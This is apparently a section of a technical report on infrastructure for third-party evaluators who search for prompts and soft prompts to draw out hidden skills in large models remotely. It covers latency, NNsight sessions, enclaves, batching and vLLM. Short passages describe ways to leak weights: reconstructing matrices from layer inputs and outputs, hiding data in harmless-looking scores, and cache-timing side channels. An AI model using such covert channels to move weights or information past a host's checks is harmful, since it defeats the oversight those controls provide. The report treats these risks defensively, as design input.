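|---|---|---|---|
| One score for each of 512 candidates | 2 kB | under 0.1 ms | under 0.1 seconds |
| The best 256 swaps for each of 20 positions | 20 kB | 0.3 ms | 0.2 seconds |
| All 512 candidates, as token numbers | 205 kB | 3 ms | 2 seconds |
| Gradient at the input vectors of one prompt | 1.6 MB | 27 ms | 14 seconds |
| Estimated effect of every swap at 20 positions | 4 MB | 67 ms | 33 seconds |
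| Hidden states at one layer, all candidates | 839 MB | 14 seconds | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Logits for every token position, all candidates | 10.2 GB | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 23 hours 42 minutes |
| Hidden states at all 80 layers, all candidates | 67 GB | 18 minutes 38 seconds | 6.5 days |

The search needs only the first three rows. The server can rank the swaps and return the shortlist, which the evaluator's program can use to build the candidates. The server can then score them and return 512 scores. This exchange transfers about 227 kB per step and adds two seconds to the whole search, so nearly all of r is fixed delay.

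That works only if the interface lets the evaluator run the ranking and scoring on the server. If it returns raw hidden states and the evaluator has to rank and score locally, the same search takes two hours longer.

Returning a gradient for every candidate would be just as slow, because the gradient at the input vectors has as many numbers as one layer's hidden states.

Computing a steering vector also requires less data transfer if the server averages the activations before the download. Suppose an evaluator averages activations over 200 puzzles of 100 tokens each, at all 80 layers. Averaging on the server reduces the download from 26 GB to 1.3 MB.

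### When the user's computer does part of the work

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which volunteers each load a few consecutive layers of a large model, and hidden states are sent over the network from one volunteer's machine to the next. The user's own computer turns tokens into input vectors, sends them to the first machine, and uses the hidden states returned by the last to compute the probabilities for the next token. It also stores any soft prompt that the user is training. The volunteers' machines can run backward passes and return gradients, but they do not update the model's weights.

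In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues split a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 across three machines and varied bandwidth and network delay separately. The times below are calculated from the speeds they report.

| Bandwidth and network round trip | Each generated token | One pass over 128 tokens | One pass over 8,192 tokens |
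|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 0.44 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 53 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 0.44 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.64 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 64 seconds |

A tenfold cut in bandwidth did not change generation speed, because the hidden state for a single token is only 16 kB. The longer network delay added 0.2 seconds per token, about what four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds would add (one to the first machine, two between machines and one back to the user). Over a 100-token answer, the delay adds up to 20 seconds. NDIF can generate the whole answer on the server, so that the network delay applies only once.

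The longer delay added only about 9% to the time for the large batch. A step of the example search is even larger, at 51,200 candidate tokens, so network delay would be a small part of its time. Bandwidth matters more for large batches. When BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, ran on three faster machines, the tenfold cut in bandwidth reduced large-batch speed from 254 to 182 tokens per second.

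Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals by running private copies of both on a server with one GPU, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two performed about equally well on plain inference, where the user changes nothing inside the model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had NDIF send the final hidden states back to the user, as Petals did, though NDIF could have returned just the next token.

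NDIF was much faster than Petals at activation patching. Petals cannot change an activation on the server, so it sends the hidden states to the user's computer, which edits them and sends them back for the remaining layers. NDIF makes the change on the server and returns only the score that measures its effect. If the example search used Petals' method to change one layer's hidden states for every candidate, each step would move 839 MB in each direction and take 28 seconds, adding up to nearly four hours over the whole search.

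The test may have favoured Petals, since it used a single server and so had no hops between volunteers' machines. Petals can also compress hidden states to half their size without noticeably reducing the quality of the generated text. That would cut the four hours to two, still far more than the six minutes of fixed delay.

Soft-prompt training on Petals transfers data four times per step. The client sends the input vectors and receives the final hidden states, then sends the gradient and receives the gradient for the soft prompt. For the earlier example's batches of 32 texts, each 200 vectors long including its soft prompt, the four transfers total 419 MB. A service that accepted the text as tokens and returned only the soft prompt's gradient would transfer about 3.3 MB.

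Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues also measured training speed, using BLOOM on three machines with a 1 Gbit/s connection. With 32 texts of 128 tokens and a soft prompt of 16 vectors, Petals processed 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass. At those speeds, a training step takes a little over a minute, so 30,000 steps would take about 22 days. The backward pass was slower partly because Petals discards activations and recalculates them.

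Some users accept the extra traffic for privacy. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes dividing a model between a trusted local device and an untrusted cloud server. An evaluator with confidential test questions might want something similar, but Petals offers little protection, because whoever runs the first layers may be able to recover the text. A developer with a secret model would also object to Petals because the user's computer holds some of the model's parameters (3.6 billion for BLOOM).

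### Slow downloads and interrupted runs

Large downloads caused problems in a pilot of eDIF, a European service built on NDIF's software (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). From May 12 to June 25, 2025, the pilot gave 16 researchers from seven countries access to a server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which had eight graphics processors and hosted models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers mainly studied how models work, using methods such as activation patching, rather than running long searches.

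Some participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. Data size alone could explain this, since the 26 GB of activations in the steering example would take 35 minutes to download over a 100 Mbit/s connection. Participants asked for compressed outputs and for a way to run several operations in one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then analysing them. Combining operations would help more where it applies, because selecting activations on the server can make a download thousands of times smaller, while compression might halve it.

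The pilot also had server instability, frozen models and interrupted runs, and participants asked for automatic retries and better handling of dropped connections. Heithoff and colleagues consider the error rate acceptable for a pilot at a small institution. Traffic peaked at just over 700 requests in a day. The example search alone would send 1,000, so the pilot provides little evidence of how such a service would handle several searches at once.

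Participants still thought eDIF saved them time. About half of respondents estimated savings of 10–30%, a third estimated 30–50%, and one estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues caution that few participants gave feedback, and these shares are consistent with as few as six respondents. The estimates also cover the researchers' whole workflow, including setting up a large model, which a long search requires only once.

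Interruptions are a bigger problem for a search than for a single experiment, because a search has more chances to fail. If one request in a thousand fails, a run of 1,000 requests has only a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. If one in a hundred fails, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A program that restarts from the beginning after every failure could then run for months without finishing.

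A prompt search can recover from a failed request with little extra work. The current prompt takes up about 400 bytes, so the evaluator's program can save it after every step and repeat only the request that failed. If one request in a hundred fails, this adds about ten requests over the whole search. A soft-prompt run needs to save a few megabytes, including any running averages its update rule uses.

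Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested a version of this idea for text generation, with a smaller BLOOM model divided into four stages. Their method keeps a copy of what the user's computer has sent to each stage, so that a replacement machine can continue from where the failed one stopped. They compared it with ordinary generation that restarts after a failure. On 1,024-token texts with no failures, ordinary generation was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second against 10.7. When one transfer in a thousand failed, ordinary generation fell to 0.48 tokens per second and their method to 7.76.

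An evaluator can avoid most of the round trips by bundling many steps into one request, but a crash can then destroy hours of work unless the server saves the state of the search along the way.

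## Running the search loop on the server

A remote search spends so long waiting because the model and the program that picks the next step run on different machines. If the host lets the evaluator run that program on the server, the steps still have to run in order, but only the initial request and the final result cross the network. In the time formula, D falls to one or close to it, and C / R stays the same.

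Hosts can give evaluators different amounts of control over what runs on the server. A host might accept a description of an experiment, or run any code the evaluator sends. It might instead keep the evaluator's program off the server and offer a short list of training operations, or a complete training job. Giving evaluators more freedom increases the harm a careless or dishonest one could do.

### Sending the experiment

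NNsight, the library behind the NDIF service, sends the host what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. A model's computation is already a graph of operations and the values that pass between them, and the intervention graph adds the evaluator's own operations to it. A connection called a getter takes a value out of the model, and a setter puts one back in. To steer a model at layer 20, the evaluator needs a getter for that layer's output, an operation that adds the steering vector, and a setter that replaces the output with the sum.

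The combined graph can't contain a cycle. An evaluator can use the output of layer 20 to change layer 60, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 20 has already run. An optimization search uses the score at the end of a pass to change the prompt at the beginning, so it needs a new pass for every change.

NNsight's Session puts many passes into one request. The request can also include a loop and an optimizer, which is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. A soft-prompt run on the timetabling puzzles would go as follows:

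1. The evaluator's program sends the puzzles, the correct answers, the starting soft prompt P and the loop. With 2,000 puzzles of 100 tokens each, the puzzles take up 0.8 MB and P takes up 1.6 MB.
2. The server picks 32 puzzles and puts 100 placeholder tokens in front of each. A setter replaces the placeholders' input vectors with P.
3. The server runs the batch forwards, calculates the probability of the correct answers and runs a backward pass as far as P.
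4. The optimizer updates P, which stays in the server's memory, and the loop returns to the second step.
5. After 30,000 rounds, the server returns the final P and a list of scores.

Running the search loop on the server replaces the 30,000 dependent requests with one. At one minute per request, the waiting time falls from 21 days to a minute. The computation still takes about five hours and 20 minutes at the illustrative speed of 20,000 tokens per second, if a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass.

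The example search is slightly harder to write this way because the program has to choose between candidates at every step. Values inside the session don't exist on the evaluator's computer until the session ends, so the request has to include the rule for choosing. Ordinary tensor operations can express this rule, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NNsight covers all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental operations.

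The example search needs one request instead of 1,000 when it is written as a session. This saves nearly 17 hours if each request takes a minute, but only about six minutes at the delay measured on NDIF for a 70-billion-parameter model. The evaluator might therefore reasonably run the loop on their own machine when the queue is short.

A session also has to fit in the server's memory. The logits for all 512 candidates would take 10.2 GB if the server kept them for every token position. The loop can test 64 candidates at a time, which reduces this to about 1.3 GB, and can discard the logits once it has the scores.

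The official package page for *nnsight*, at version 0.8.4 in November 2026, has examples of editing activations, taking gradients with respect to internal values and running an experiment on NDIF. It lists sessions as a feature but gives no limits on their running time or memory, so an evaluator needs to get them from the host before planning a search. If the host stopped every job after an hour, the example search would fit into one job and the soft-prompt run would need six.

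NNsight can also submit a job without blocking. The evaluator's program gets a job number and checks later whether the job has finished, so it doesn't have to keep a connection open for five hours.

It is less clear whether gradients work remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include gradients in the experiments that a researcher can send to NDIF, but according to *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, they do not work remotely. The guide's examples use different code from the current package page, so it may describe an older version. An evaluator can check by requesting the gradient for one short prompt. If the request fails, the evaluator can still run steering sweeps and trial-and-error prompt searches on the server, but not soft-prompt training or the example search.

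### Sending arbitrary code

An evaluator who can send arbitrary code to the server can run the whole search in one request, without fitting it to a particular library. Anthropic's researchers worked in a similar way with Garçon, an internal tool from 2021 for studying models on remote servers. Each Garçon user needed a separate copy of the model.

Giving each user a separate copy of the model makes sense because arbitrary code running in a shared process could overwrite the weights, fill the memory or read another user's prompts. With separate copies, one user's mistake spoils only their own experiment. But each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors, so ten users need at least 20, even if most are idle.

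Separate copies protect users from one another, but they do not stop a user from taking the weights. This matters less inside a company, where the researchers are employees and may already have access to them. An outside evaluator with the same freedom could copy the weights to a file and send it elsewhere, unless the host cut the machine off from the network and checked everything that left it.

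Intervention graphs are meant to avoid this problem by restricting requests to operations known to the host, so many users can safely share one copy of the model. The difference between the two approaches is less clear on the current *nnsight* page, which describes the contents of a request as ordinary Python that runs alongside the forward pass. Python can open files and contact other machines, so a host that accepts it has to restrict the code as well as the tensor operations.

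### Calling a fixed set of operations

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, keeps the evaluator's code off the server. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, the user writes a loop on an ordinary laptop that specifies the data, the training objective and the optimizer settings, and Tinker's servers train a LoRA adapter. The loop's two main calls are `forward_backward`, which runs a forward and backward pass on a batch, and `optim_step`, which updates the adapter.

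As in the slow arrangement described earlier, the search takes 30,000 steps, with at least one exchange for each. But the adapter stays on the server, so the laptop can request the next step without waiting for the result of the current one. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* advises users to submit both calls together and to send the next batch before the current one finishes. The server then always has a step waiting, and the laptop's delay overlaps with the computation instead of adding to the total time.

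That works only if the evaluator can choose the next batch in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a task before anyone can score the attempt, and the next round of attempts should come from the updated model. If the evaluator scores the attempts locally, each request again depends on earlier results, and the evaluator has to wait at least once per round.

*Under the Hood* does not describe any call that returns input gradients, trains a soft prompt or adds a steering vector. An evaluator could use Tinker's text generation to search for prompts by trial and error, but the search might need many more steps without a gradient to propose token swaps.

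Commercial fine-tuning interfaces usually run the whole training job in one request, and the evaluator cannot control what happens between uploading the examples and receiving a tuned model to query.

The table compares the four interfaces. "Not described" means that the documentation discussed above has no such operation.

| Interface | Dependent requests, example search | Input gradients | Soft prompt | Steering vector | What the host runs |
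|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight Session | 1, if gradients work remotely | Yes, but remote support is disputed | Yes, under the same condition | Yes | The evaluator's experiment, on a shared model |
| Arbitrary code, as with Garçon | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anything, on a separate copy |
| Tinker | Cannot run it as designed | Not described | Not described | Not described | The host's own operations |
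| Typical commercial fine-tuning | Cannot run it | No | No | No | The host's own training job |

Tinker and commercial fine-tuning can help an evaluator learn whether some training brings out a hidden skill, but they do not help find a prompt for the unmodified model. At present, the interfaces that remove the waiting from a gradient-guided search also require the host to run someone else's program.

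### What could leave the server

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NNsight gives researchers access to model parameters. This does no harm on NDIF because the weights are public. If a company offered the same interface for a model with secret weights, a user could save a weight matrix as easily as a score.

A host that blocks direct reads of the weights could still leak them, because anyone who can set the input x and read the output y of a layer y = Wx can work out the matrix W from enough pairs. The host therefore has to limit how much data users can download, as well as which values they can request.

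The example search needs very little of this data if its loop runs on the server. The final prompt is 400 bytes, the scores for 500 steps add 2 kB, and a soft prompt is 1.6 MB. These would all fit well within a limit of 10 MB per job, while stealing all 140 GB of the weights would take about 14,000 jobs. If the loop runs on the evaluator's computer and downloads one layer's hidden states for every candidate, the search exports about 420 GB, three times the size of the model. Moving the loop to the server can therefore make the search safer for the host in one respect, even though the host has to run the evaluator's code.

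A limit on size does not stop every leak. A few bytes can reveal how many layers a model has, which a developer may regard as secret, and an evaluator could hide information in harmless-looking scores. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend further controls that address some of these risks, including secure enclaves (environments that users cannot export data from), isolated ("sandboxed") fine-tuning, reviewed logs of each session, and access that expires automatically. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google.

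Two of their recommendations could hinder a legitimate search. One is to review users' query patterns to catch people trying to reconstruct the model. A search that tests 256,000 nearly identical prompts might well be flagged, so the evaluator should describe the search to the host beforehand. The other is a contract term against "distillation-style" data logging, where distillation means training a copy of a model on the original's outputs. An evaluator who logs the logits of every candidate could accidentally break this term. Storing the full log on the server and exporting only the scores would probably satisfy both the host and the evaluator.

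Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Their category covers changes to activations, weights and safety controls, which differ greatly in how long they last. A steering vector has no effect after the pass that uses it, and a LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but retraining the shared weights could affect every later user. Their report calls its ratings indicative, and a host could reasonably treat a steering sweep as less risky than the rating suggests, as long as the server deletes the vector afterwards.

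*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines several of these protections. Encrypted hardware would run the model, a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would let evaluators use internal signals without seeing the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they could take away. According to the proposal, the hardware is ready for real use. The interface, which a search loop would depend on, is only a design so far. Nobody yet knows whether it would allow a backward pass inside a loop, or how much it would slow one down.

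### Confidential computing

Running the search loop on the server creates a risk for the evaluator as well as the host. The loop contains the test questions and the scoring method, and it often reveals which skill the evaluator suspects the model has. A developer who saw this information could train the next model to pass the test.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so that the owner of the machine cannot read it, and signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test a proprietary Google model on prompts that Google could not see. Their procedure has the following steps:

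1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed on.
2. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first provide a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
3. The model owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the test and its code.
4. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
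5. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever side the two have chosen.

Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This would suit a search loop quite well, because most of the loop consists of standard tensor operations. The evaluator could therefore hide the scoring method and still show that the hidden code cannot leak the weights through the network. The host would also have to check the results, because an evaluator could copy weights into something that looks like a soft prompt.

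Trask and colleagues ran their pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a single Nvidia H100 processor. No model had ever processed the prompts, which came from a reserve set in the AILuminate safety benchmark. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests sent fixed prompts through the model, without gradients, changes to activations or a long-running search.

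The evaluator still had to trust Google a good deal, because Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the fingerprint. The team could not replace all of Google's private code with open-source code, so nobody outside the company could inspect everything that ran. AVERI, an auditing institute that took part, knowingly accepted this. An enclave protects the user best when the cloud provider and the chip maker have no reason to work together against the user, and it protects less when the cloud provider is also the developer under test.

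Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computation at less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia blog post and did not measure in the pilot. If it holds for the example search, it adds about a minute to the 21 minutes of remote computation. But a 70-billion-parameter model needs more than one processor, and encrypting the traffic between them might increase the overhead. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many processors for later work.

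Measurements of how much time and compute the other protections take are hard to find. A program that checks file sizes should take almost no time, while a person who reads session logs could take days. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* leaves building and testing its interface to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, and a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

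### Waiting for approval

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. This could cancel the benefit of moving the loop to the server. Suppose the host needs two working days to approve a program, and each request to its ordinary interface takes a minute. The example search would finish through the ordinary interface in about 17 hours, before the host had approved it to run on the server. Two days of review would be worthwhile for the soft-prompt run, which would otherwise spend 21 days waiting.

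Running the loop on the server compares less favorably if the evaluator has to change the program. Ten revisions at two working days each take 20 working days, which is longer than the waiting time in the soft-prompt run would have been.

An evaluator can avoid most repeat reviews by separating the program from its settings. If the target text, the numbers of steps and candidates, and the random seed are in a separate file, one approved program can run many searches. The host may still want to check that the settings stay within agreed limits, but this takes much less work than reading new code. A host that already supports NNsight could approve the library once, with a list of permitted operations, so that evaluators' experiments need no individual review.

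Review also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues name security and limited capacity inside companies as the two main obstacles to wider access. They suggest that companies follow shared standards, to reduce negotiation, and appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. Both would help here, since a reviewer who has read one search program will get through the next one faster.

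### Debugging and stopping early

A loop on the server is harder to watch than one on the evaluator's own machine. If the score falls when it should rise, an evaluator running the loop locally can stop it, find the mistake and start again within minutes, while a loop on the server might optimize in the wrong direction for five hours before anyone notices. This is one reason to prefer an interface like Tinker, where the loop stays on the user's laptop, for work that Tinker supports.

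Evaluators can catch many mistakes before they send anything to the server. NNsight can check the shapes and types of all the values in an experiment without running the model, which catches errors such as a steering vector of the wrong length. The same code runs on a small local model, so an evaluator could try 20 steps on GPT-2, confirm that the score rises, and then switch to the large model by changing the model and layer names.

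A trial on a small model is a poor guide to memory use on a model hundreds of times larger, and a step size that works for one soft prompt may be far too big for another. The first run on the large model should therefore be short. Ten steps of the example search take about 26 seconds at 20,000 tokens per second, which is enough to see whether the program works and how long a step takes.

The loop can also stop itself, for example when the best score has not improved for 100 steps. The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule in advance and report it, because a search that stopped early is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Regular saves on the server let the evaluator review the search and restart it after a crash.

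If the server does not save anything during a job, the evaluator can split the search into several jobs, each of which starts from the prompt that the last one returned. More jobs mean more waiting, while fewer jobs mean more lost work when one crashes. With m jobs, a wait of w per job, T seconds of computation in total and F expected crashes, the extra time is about

m × w + F × T / (2m)

because a crash destroys half a job on average. The estimate works when crashes are rare within any one job. The extra time is smallest when m is near √(F × T / 2w).

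The example search has T = 1,280 seconds. If one step in a thousand crashes the job, F is 0.5, and the table gives the results for a one-minute wait.

| Jobs | Steps per job | Waiting | Expected repeated work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 minute | about 5 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| 2 | 250 | 2 minutes | about 3 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 10 minutes | about half a minute | about 11 minutes |

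Two jobs are fastest on average, but ten are worth the extra six minutes or so because the evaluator can check the search after every 50 steps and catch mistakes early.

The soft-prompt run has to be split, because at the same crash rate a single job of 30,000 steps has almost no chance of finishing. The formula gives about 70 jobs of about 430 steps each, which would add two to three hours to the five hours of computation.

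## Sharing one model between many users

A search that runs on the server avoids most of the round trips, but it still shares processors with other users unless the host dedicates a copy of the model to it. Co-tenancy, in which several users share one loaded copy, lowers the host's cost per request. In the time formula, it affects the queue wait q and the rate R at which the evaluator's own work gets done. How much a search gains or loses from sharing depends mostly on how many tokens it processes at once.

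### Memory speed and arithmetic speed

A processor has to fetch each of the model's weights from memory before it can multiply by it. Once fetched, a weight can be used for every token in a batch, so fetching the weights takes as long for one token as for 200. Hosts therefore combine requests from many users into batches. Adding tokens to a batch takes almost no extra time until the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

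Suppose a processor performs F operations per second and reads M bytes per second from its memory. A model with N parameters at two bytes each takes 2N / M seconds to read, and a forward pass over b tokens takes 2Nb / F seconds of arithmetic. The two times are equal when

b = F / M

The faster version of Nvidia's H100 processor performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the crossover is at about 300 tokens. The crossover doesn't depend on the size of the model, which cancels out, or on how many H100s the model is split across, because each one increases F and M in the same proportion.

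The table applies this to single forward passes of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, assuming memory and arithmetic both run at full speed. A pass takes about as long as the larger of its memory time and its arithmetic time.

| Forward pass | Tokens | Reading the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token of one user's answer | 1 | 5.2 ms | 0.02 ms |
| One prompt, for a gradient | 100 | 5.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
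| One batch of soft-prompt training | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 112 ms |
| 512 candidate prompts | 51,200 | 5.2 ms | 896 ms |

The gradient request uses only a third of the arithmetic the processors could do while reading the weights. Its backward pass reads the weights again and leaves as much arithmetic unused. The host could therefore run gradient requests from three evaluators together in about the time one takes.

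Combining them does not mix up the results. If the three prompts are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the server can add up the scores,

S = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + s₃(x₃)

and run one backward pass from S. The second and third prompts have no effect on s₁, so the gradient of S with respect to x₁ is exactly the gradient that the first evaluator asked for.

Testing 512 candidates involves 170 times as many tokens as the crossover and fills all eight processors by itself. Large models rarely run at full arithmetic speed. At 40% of that speed, the test takes about 2.2 seconds, or 19 minutes over 500 steps. That is about 23,000 tokens per second, close to the illustrative 20,000 used so far. Combining the test with another user's requests saves almost nothing, and two evaluators who run the example search on the same machine each get about half the speed.

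The test also delays other users. An answer arriving at 50 tokens per second would freeze for 2.2 seconds at every step of the search. The host can shorten each pause to about 90 milliseconds by testing 20 candidates at a time and serving other users in between. The serving program vLLM has a similar feature, called chunked prefill, that processes long prompts in pieces.

In practice the crossover may be lower than 300 tokens. If the arithmetic reached 40% of its peak speed while the memory ran at full speed, the crossover would fall to 120 tokens, and a 100-token gradient pass would leave little spare capacity to share. Slow software can also add more delay than arithmetic or memory speed. A single H100 can read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in less than a hundredth of a second. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on a model of that size with 32 examples,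 using a local machine with four H100s, and it took about a third of a second. Even if patching needs a few passes, most of that time must have been spent on something other than reading the weights or multiplying by them.

### Continuous batching

Text generation gains the most from sharing because each pass adds only one token to each answer. A simple server might collect 32 requests and run them together until all are finished. If 31 of the answers have 50 tokens and one has 500, 31 of the 32 places in the batch are empty for the last 450 passes.

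Orca, a research system from 2022, instead updated the batch after every pass, replacing finished answers with waiting requests. This is called continuous batching, and vLLM and most other production servers now use it.

vLLM also manages memory carefully. For every token in a text, the server stores keys and values, which are intermediate results that the attention calculation needs when it processes later tokens. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these take up about 330 kB per token. vLLM stores them in small blocks and adds blocks as an answer grows, so it doesn't have to reserve space for the longest possible answer. Eight 80-gigabyte processors have about 500 GB left after loading the weights, enough for the keys and values of 1.5 million tokens.

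A steering sweep of 40,000 answers, each 100 tokens long, would take nearly six hours if the model generated them one at a time, because the processors would have to read all the weights for every token. In full batches at 40% efficiency, the sweep takes about six minutes.

The same prompt can get a slightly different score depending on how many requests from other users are in its batch. Computers round the result of every addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and the server may use a different order for a different batch size. The difference in score could decide a near tie between two candidates and change the rest of the search, which would make the run impossible to repeat exactly. vLLM's documentation lists a "batch invariance" feature meant to prevent this. Without such a feature, the evaluator can at least score the final prompt several times.

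### Why production servers suit generation better than gradients

A backward pass needs activations from every layer of the forward pass, but a server built for generation discards nearly all of them and keeps only the keys and values.

The server could store each layer's input and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the stored inputs take up 1.3 MB per token, or 131 MB for one 100-token prompt and 8.4 GB for a batch of soft-prompt training. Eight H100s have room for that, but only if the host reserves the memory in advance. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* warns that vLLM takes nearly all of the GPU's memory by default, and most of what remains after loading the weights goes to the key-value cache.

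The software is also an obstacle. Production servers get much of their speed from kernels, small programs written for one calculation on one type of processor, and many of these have no backward version. Hosts also often compress the weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, in a layout designed for computing Wx quickly, while a backward pass has to compute Wᵀg. If the server rounds the activations too, the exact gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass has to use an approximation.

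Computing gradients is still possible, but someone would have to write and maintain the missing code. According to a note in the source code of the third-party library unitorch, vLLM does not support training mode. It does accept input vectors in place of tokens, so an evaluator could train a soft prompt on another copy of the model and test it on a vLLM server.

A host could divide the example search in a similar way. Testing candidates makes up more than 99% of the computation and needs only forward passes, which a production server does well. A second copy of the model, running in ordinary PyTorch on two H100s, could supply the gradients. Reading the weights twice on those two processors takes about 42 milliseconds, and each step of the search lasts more than two seconds, so in principle one copy could serve about 50 searches at once. It wouldn't matter much if the production copy used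 compressed weights and the other did not, because the search uses the gradient only to propose swaps, which the production copy then tests.

Soft-prompt training gains nothing from this arrangement, because half of its computation is backward passes.

### Reusing a shared prefix

Changing one token doesn't affect the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the server can store them for the prefix that the candidates share and reuse them. vLLM can do this with automatic prefix caching.

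The saving depends on where the adjustable tokens are. Suppose each 100-token candidate contains a 70-token puzzle, 20 adjustable tokens and a 10-token answer. If the adjustable tokens come after the puzzle, all 512 candidates begin with the same 70 tokens. A swap at a random adjustable position also leaves the adjustable tokens before it unchanged, 9.5 on average, so the server processes only about 20.5 tokens per candidate. This cuts the step from 51,200 tokens to about 10,500, and from 2.2 seconds to about half a second.

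If the adjustable tokens come first, only the 9.5 tokens before an average swap stay the same, and the saving is less than 10%.

Both figures are too high for a real server, which reuses only complete blocks of keys and values. With blocks of 16 tokens, the savings fall from 80% to 72% with the puzzle first, and from just under 10% to 3% with the adjustable tokens first. Putting the puzzle first makes the search faster, but the evaluator also has to consider whether a prompt placed after the puzzle brings out the skill as well as one placed before it.

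An evaluator with confidential tests should ask whether the host shares this cache between customers. A prompt with a cached beginning gets a faster response, so another user could guess a test question, send it and learn from the response time whether someone had already used it. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this and barely reduces cache reuse in a search, because nearly all of that reuse is between the search's own prompts.

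### Different adapters and steering vectors in one batch

Users who have customized a model can still share its weights if each customization affects only that user's tokens. A LoRA adapter meets this condition. It replaces y = Wx with

y = Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. The server computes Wx for everyone in one operation, then uses a special kernel to apply the right A and B to each user's tokens. Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems, were designed for this, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit both with serving many trained adapters efficiently.

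For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in the earlier example, one adapter adds 0.4% to the numbers that the processor has to read, and ten adapters in one batch add 4%. An evaluator who has trained ten adapters on different sets of puzzles could therefore test them all together at nearly the speed of testing one. The advantage shrinks with more adapters, and with 256 different ones the processor would spend as long reading adapters as reading the matrix.

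Different steering vectors can share a batch too. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 add-on for vLLM published through a UK government software account, works as follows:

1. The user attaches a steering vector, or a request for certain activations, to an ordinary generation request.
2. vLLM puts the request into a batch with others.
3. During the forward pass, the add-on looks up which tokens belong to which request.
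4. It adds each vector only to the tokens of the request that asked for it.
5. It copies any requested activations to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the answer.

Its developers tested it by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving the activations of one layer. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, 8.1 times faster than the standard Transformers library and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular research tool. They ran all the tests on the cluster for which they had optimized their software, which they acknowledge may have favoured it. The test saved activations without steering, so it doesn't show how fast a batch with many different vectors would run.

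Mixing vectors within a batch may make little difference for one large sweep. With 200 tasks per setting, the server could run one setting at a time and still generate 200 answers per batch. Mixing helps more when each setting has only a few tasks, or when several evaluators run small sweeps at once.

*vLLM-Lens* also runs on very large models. It ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers trained on activations) over 371 samples from a trillion-parameter model in four and a half minutes, using four machines with four H100s each. However, the add-on works only with the hidden states passed between layers and does not offer gradients.

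Some changes are harder to batch across users. If one user edits the matrix W directly, the server can no longer compute Wx for everyone in one operation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues handle such edits on NDIF by giving users a copy of the parameters, which protects other users but takes extra memory.

### Shared batches on NDIF

NDIF's designers intended from early on to run experiments from several users at once. A July 2024 memo by Bau, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, included a diagram of the planned service with "multi-tenant remote execution" and parallel requests.

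The system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues later described was more limited. They write in the main text that NDIF runs users' experiments concurrently, but an appendix specifies "sequential co-tenancy", in which users share one loaded copy of the model and take turns running experiments on it. This avoids loading the weights separately for each user, but a 100-token gradient request runs alone on the processors and leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused.

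The appendix also gives a plan for parallel co-tenancy, in which several users would share a single pass. Each experiment would record which rows of the batch belong to it. During the pass, the server would give each experiment only its own rows and carry gradients back through them.

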